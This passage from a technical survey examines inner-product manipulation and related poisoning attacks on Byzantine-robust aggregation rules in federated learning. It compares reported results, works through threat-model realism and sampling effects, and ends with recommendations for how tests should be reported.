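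Cao and colleagues searched numerically for the vectors that would most damage FLTrust. Their attacker knows everything, including the server's gradient, and tries to push each coordinate of the output as far as possible in the direction opposite to its normal sign. The search starts from the attack on the trimmed mean and improves each vector in 100 small steps along random directions. With 20% of clients malicious and representative root data, the error rate rose by at most three percentage points on each of six datasets. FLTrust withstood this attack with malicious shares of 40% to 60%, depending on the dataset.

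With representative root data, the adaptive attack's final error rate matched that of the attack it started from on all six datasets, to the nearest percentage point. The search tried a hundred random directions, which cover very little of a space with hundreds of thousands of dimensions, so a better search might do more harm. The search did raise the error rate when the root data was biased. On MNIST with 80% of the root data from one class, the error rate was 16% under the starting attack and 90% under the adaptive one. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that stronger attacks may exist.

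Yue and colleagues argue that even defences presented as needing no knowledge of the attack rely on hidden assumptions about it, such as that attackers change the length of their updates. Their own defence switches between several aggregation rules. They then designed an attack, Trapsetter, which steers the model towards a nearby point where it performs badly, rather than opposing the honest update. They report that it does 5 to 15% more damage than earlier attacks.

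## How strong the attack is in practice

An IPM attacker needs control of some clients in the round, an estimate of the honest clients' mean gradient, and honest gradients noisy enough to hide a reversed vector. Experiments usually provide all three. Xie and colleagues gave the attacker 44% of the clients against Krum and 48% against the median, along with the exact honest mean, and used batches of only 50 examples. An attacker on a deployed system would have to obtain these advantages first.

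### How many clients an attacker can control

Attack papers commonly assume that about 20% of clients are malicious. Mouri, Ridowan and Adnan (2026), in *XFED*, point out that this means 200,000 compromised devices in a system with a million participants. At 44%, it would be 440,000. The attacker must also coordinate these devices, usually through a botnet that firewalls may detect, while phones join and leave unpredictably. Shejwalkar and colleagues argued in 2022 that these costs and risks make coordinated attacks impractical. The 20% figure comes from earlier attack research and is an estimate of what an attacker needs, not a count of compromised phones.

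Fake clients running on emulators would be cheaper than hijacked phones, but a system that verifies its clients may reject them. Mouri and colleagues consider malware more realistic. In their hypothetical example, the malware spreads through malicious apps, detects when a phone takes part in federated learning, and alters the update before the phone sends it.

Some federated systems consist of tens or hundreds of organisations, such as hospitals, that all take part in every round. Mouri and colleagues think a coordinated attack on several well-monitored organisations is unrealistic. But compromising a single organisation can be enough to make Krum fail. By the earlier approximation, Krum selects the update from one Byzantine client among 25 once the noise-to-signal ratio exceeds about 1.2.

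### Client sampling

Systems with millions of phones draw a small subset in each round, so the number of attackers varies. If 20% of all phones are compromised and the server draws 25, five attackers take part on average. By our calculation, 11 or more take part in about one round in 180, and attackers are a majority in about one in 2,700. Xie and colleagues' experiments had at least 11 attackers in every round.

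The next table, also calculated for this text, assumes 100 clients per round and ε = 0.1. It gives the average factor multiplying the true gradient, where 1 means full progress and a negative value means a reversed step. The Krum column assumes that Krum selects a reversed vector in every round that contains one, which requires a noise-to-signal ratio above about 1.2. The median column assumes a ratio in the hundreds.

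| Share of all devices compromised | Rounds with at least one attacker | Factor for Krum | Factor for the median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 10% | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| 1% | 63% | 0.30 | 0.92 |
| 5% | 99% | −0.09 | 0.60 |
| 20% | nearly all | −0.10 | −0.04 |

One compromised device is enough to spoil a round of Krum, so Krum's average step reverses once about 2.4% of devices are compromised. At 0.1%, the attacker spoils one round in ten, and the other nine easily offset the damage. The median tolerates a much larger share of compromised devices.

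Adding clients to a round does not make the median safer against a fixed share of attackers. With 20% of clients Byzantine and ε = 0.1, its factor is 0.22 for 25 clients and about −0.10 for 1,000, because the Byzantine copies cover the middle of the ordering more reliably as the number of clients grows.

### Knowledge and coordination

Threat models differ in what attackers can see. In *Byzantine-Robust and Differentially Private Federated Optimization under Weaker Assumptions* (Islamov, Malinovsky and colleagues, 2026), attackers can observe the other clients' updates. In Mouri and colleagues' threat model, each attacker sees only its own device's data and the models that the server broadcasts, and attackers cannot communicate with each other.

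Their attack, XFED, works within these limits. Each device computes an honest update and adds a fixed perturbation, whose size it estimates from the sequence of past models. Mouri and colleagues report that XFED got past eight defences on six datasets and outperformed six existing attacks.

IPM can also work without coordination if ε is small. Each Byzantine client computes an honest gradient vᵢ on its own data and sends −εvᵢ. At ε = 0.1 this reduces the noise variance by a factor of 100, so the reversed vectors lie close together. Using the same approximation as before, the table gives the noise-to-signal ratio above which Krum selects such a vector when 11 of 25 clients are Byzantine and all clients hold similar data.

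| Scale ε | All attackers send −εv̄ | Each attacker reverses its own gradient |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| 0.5 | 0.21 | 0.27 |
| 1 | 0.37 | never |

The difficulty of running a botnet therefore does little to protect Krum against short vectors. Uncoordinated vectors also differ from one another in direction as much as honest ones do, so a defence that looks for duplicate vectors would miss them. An attacker still needs a good estimate of the honest mean to use longer vectors.

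### Noise added for privacy

The noise-to-signal ratio depends on the training procedure, which the attacker does not control. Some systems raise the ratio by having clients add random noise to each gradient before sending it, to protect their users' data. Guerraoui and colleagues prove that no aggregation rule can then satisfy, for every model, the type of noise condition used in Krum's theorem, because the added noise remains when the gradient approaches zero.

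The privacy noise can be large. Guerraoui and colleagues trained a network with 79,510 parameters and limited each example's gradient to a length of 2. For the 60,000 training images of Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing pictures, their noise formula implies that privacy noise alone makes S/‖g‖² at least 38 with batches of 50 and at least about 0.7 with batches of 1,000, at the weakest privacy level they tested. The worker momentum they used (β = 0.99) can lower both values by a factor of up to 199.

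One set of experiments tested Krum, the median, Bulyan and minimum-diameter averaging with 3 or 6 of 15 clients Byzantine, leaving out Bulyan when there were 6. With 3 attackers using inner-product manipulation and the weakest privacy protection, all four rules reached nearly the same accuracy. With 6 attackers and the strongest privacy protection, the rules differed widely, and minimum-diameter averaging did best. In the harder settings, clients needed batches of at least 1,000 to match the accuracy that training without attackers reached with batches of about 50.

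ALIE did more damage than IPM in these experiments. With 6 ALIE attackers and the strongest privacy setting, accuracy stayed well below 60% even with batches of 1,500, compared with 84–85% without attackers or privacy noise. Guerraoui and colleagues kept IPM's scale at ε = 0.1 throughout, so the comparison does not show how much damage IPM could do with a better-chosen scale.

### Choosing the scale

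Karimireddy and colleagues also fixed ε at 0.1, while Shome and Eiers used 10 in their main comparison. A test at 0.1 mainly shows whether a defence does worse than a plain average by favouring the reversed vectors. At 10, a plain average fails if attackers make up more than about 9% of the clients, but a defence can succeed by rejecting long vectors, so the test shows little about how it handles short ones.

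Xiang and colleagues simulated an attacker that tries a range of scales in each round and keeps the one that moves the server's output R furthest from the honest mean v̄, measured by ‖R − v̄‖. Ergisi and colleagues used the same criterion to test ProDiGy, and Shome and Eiers used it in their adaptive test of CRAFT.

The output furthest from v̄ does not always have a negative inner product with it. If v̄ is 1, an output of 3 is further away than an output of −0.5, but only −0.5 points in the opposite direction. Whether the attacker maximizes distance or seeks a negative inner product matters against Krum, because the honest vectors are also far from v̄. The following example, calculated for this text, has 5 attackers among 25 clients, S/‖g‖² = 10 and a search over three scales.

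| Scale ε | Vector Krum selects | Squared distance from v̄, in units of ‖g‖² | Average direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | reversed | 1.8 | wrong |
| 1 | reversed | 6.0 | wrong |
| 10 | honest | 9.5 | right |

The scale found by a search depends on its grid as well as its criterion. Maximizing the distance gives ε = 10, at which the attack fails, while minimizing the inner product gives ε = 1. With a finer grid, both searches would give an ε of about 2.3, the largest scale at which the aggregation rule still selects the reversed vector.

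### Comparisons with other attacks

Xiang and colleagues compared four attacks in a system of 1,000 clients, 250 of them Byzantine. Each client held images from only two of ten classes and sent one vector per round. In the mimic attack, all Byzantine clients copy one honest client, which gives that client's data too much influence. Bit-flipping is IPM with ε fixed at 1. The table shows accuracy in per cent without privacy noise or momentum at the server.

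| Data | Attack | Trimmed mean | Centred clipping | Geometric median | Coordinate-wise median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | ALIE | 80.7 | 89.8 | 67.1 | 38.9 |
| MNIST | Mimic | 70.1 | 87.5 | 40.5 | 19.3 |
| MNIST | Bit-flipping | 67.5 | 80.7 | 77.4 | 68.9 |
| MNIST | IPM, ε searched | 73.6 | 88.4 | 86.2 | 68.9 |
| Fashion-MNIST | ALIE | 68.6 | 71.7 | 62.8 | 48.0 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Mimic | 60.5 | 70.3 | 37.9 | 37.5 |
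| Fashion-MNIST | Bit-flipping | 63.5 | 65.8 | 64.0 | 59.2 |
| Fashion-MNIST | IPM, ε searched | 60.9 | 66.8 | 65.1 | 57.2 |

When clients hold such different data, copying an honest client harms both medians far more than reversing the mean does. Bit-flipping also did more damage than the searched IPM in five of the eight comparisons and tied in another. If the search range included ε = 1, the attacker often chose a scale that moved the output further instead of one that did more harm.

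The training procedure also made a large difference. In a second set of runs, the server mixed each received vector with its own previous output before aggregating. Under IPM on MNIST, this raised the coordinate-wise median's accuracy from 68.9% to 87.1%. Xiang and colleagues attribute such gains to the vectors lying closer together. But the mixing shifts and shrinks all the vectors equally, so it doesn't change which vector the median selects in each coordinate. The gain more likely came from smoother steps. The attack may also have been weaker, because the simulated attackers reversed the average of the mixed vectors.

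Liu and colleagues compared IPM with five other existing attacks and with their own attack, STRIKE, on clients whose data differed. Such clients often produce a dense group of honest vectors away from the mean of all honest vectors, and STRIKE exploits this.

1. It draws a line from the honest mean towards the coordinate-wise median of the honest vectors.
2. It picks the n − 2f honest vectors that lie furthest along this line.
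3. It places the Byzantine vectors among them, as far from the honest mean as the group's diameter allows.

The next table gives accuracy in per cent for three of the seven rules that Liu and colleagues tested. FEMNIST is a dataset of handwritten characters, for which they state a Byzantine share of 20%.

| Data | Rule | IPM | Most damaging of the five others | Least damaging of the five others | STRIKE |
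|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Multi-Krum | 47.6 | 54.8 | 59.4 | 42.9 |
| CIFAR-10 | Centred clipping | 58.8 | 51.0 | 63.1 | 50.7 |
| CIFAR-10 | DnC | 62.3 | 60.8 | 62.5 | 59.2 |
| ImageNet-12 | Multi-Krum | 52.7 | 57.5 | 68.2 | 27.2 |
| ImageNet-12 | Centred clipping | 14.3 | 11.4 | 21.0 | 8.3 |
| ImageNet-12 | DnC | 66.3 | 59.8 | 69.1 | 53.4 |
| FEMNIST | Multi-Krum | 84.1 | 62.1 | 83.2 | 22.1 |
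| FEMNIST | Centred clipping | 84.9 | 72.1 | 83.9 | 18.9 |
| FEMNIST | DnC | 83.0 | 75.4 | 83.6 | 17.6 |

Against Multi-Krum, IPM was the most damaging of the six older attacks on both photograph datasets, where it left accuracy 12 to 16 percentage points lower than the mildest attack did. On FEMNIST, it was the least damaging. DnC withstood IPM on all three datasets. Centred clipping did so badly on ImageNet-12 under every attack that its result there is weak evidence of IPM's strength. Liu and colleagues wanted to show that their own attack was stronger, so the ranking is not entirely neutral.

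Critics of IPM object that its proven result covers only a few aggregation rules. They are right about the proofs, but the attack can also harm rules the proofs don't cover, as the critics' own results for Multi-Krum show. Whether it does depends heavily on the data and the rule.

Yue and colleagues tested IPM and other attacks on 30 clients with differing data, varying the share of attackers up to 50%. No existing defence did best in every case. On Fashion-MNIST, DnC was fairly robust to IPM until attackers made up half of the clients. FreqFed, which clusters updates by their low-frequency components, resisted IPM and a backdoor attack called Neurotoxin when each was used alone, but failed when half of the attackers used IPM and the other half used Neurotoxin. Against a clustering defence, a mixture of attacks can therefore be more effective than having every attacker send the same vector.

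Yue and colleagues measure an attack's impact as |A₀ − A|, where A₀ is the accuracy without attackers and A is the accuracy under attack. Because of the absolute value, an attack that improved the model would also count as harmful.

### Misjudging the number of attackers

Krum, Multi-Krum, the trimmed mean and DnC all need an estimate of f, written f̂ here, but the two medians do not. Chen, Zhang and Huang (2025) prove in *Trade-off in Estimating the Number of Byzantine Clients in Federated Learning* that the error can be arbitrarily large when f̂ is below f. For example, if six clients send extremely large values and the trimmed mean removes only the five largest and five smallest values, one of the extreme values remains in the average.

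Overestimating f has a cost as well. Chen and colleagues prove that if f̂ is at least f, no rule built to tolerate f̂ attackers can have a robustness coefficient κ below

f̂/(n − f − f̂).

Krum combined with nearest-neighbour mixing comes within a factor of 84 of this limit. A server that prepares for 11 attackers among 25 clients must accept a κ of at least 11/14, or about 0.79, even when there are no attackers.

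These results concern the worst possible attack, but short IPM vectors behave differently. Krum selects the reversed vector only if (1 + ε)²‖g‖² is below the threshold in the following table, which was calculated for this text with 25 clients. The table also gives the factor by which the trimmed mean multiplies the gradient at ε = 0.1 when noise dominates.

| Actual f | Server's estimate f̂ | Lower limit on κ | Krum selects the reversed vector below | Factor for the trimmed mean |
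|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 0.33 | 1.6S | 0.63 |
| 5 | 11 | 1.22 | 2.0S | 0.25 |
| 11 | 5 | no guarantee | 7.7S | 0.22 |
| 11 | 11 | 3.67 | 11S | −0.09 |

Against short attack vectors, a lower estimate f̂ of the number of attackers is always better, even when it is wrong, because the trimmed mean removes fewer honest values and Krum compares each vector with more honest ones. But a low estimate makes the trimmed mean vulnerable to long attack vectors. With 11 attackers and f̂ = 5, six Byzantine values remain after trimming if all 11 lie on the same side of the honest values, and the damage grows in proportion to ε.

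Client sampling makes the number of attackers harder to estimate. If 20% of devices are compromised and the server draws 25 per round, an f̂ of 5, the average number of compromised devices drawn, is too low in 38% of rounds. An f̂ of 10 is high enough in 99% of rounds but triples the lower limit on κ in an average round, from 0.33 to 1.

### What a test should report

A low accuracy under IPM can mean that the attack reversed the steps, that it only slowed training, or that the rule would have failed anyway. A high accuracy can mean that the defence worked or that the attack had no chance. To tell these cases apart, a test needs to report the following:

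- The number of clients per round, how many are Byzantine, whether the same clients remain Byzantine throughout, and the value of f̂ that the server uses.
- The scale ε, defined by the vector −εv̄, since some papers quote ε + 1 instead. A fixed-scale test should include short, intermediate and long vectors. A search should state its range, grid and criterion.
- Whether the attackers use the true honest mean or an estimate from their own clients.
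- The batch size, momentum and any privacy noise, together with the measured ratio S/‖g‖² over the course of training. A defence that succeeds at a ratio of 0.05 may never have faced a reversed vector that could win.
- How the data are divided among clients, with results for both similar and differing data.
- The accuracy of the same rule without attackers, and of a plain average under the same attack. If the plain average does equally well, the defence has not shown any benefit.
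- The final accuracy, its variation between runs, and the share of rounds in which ⟨R, v̄⟩ was negative.
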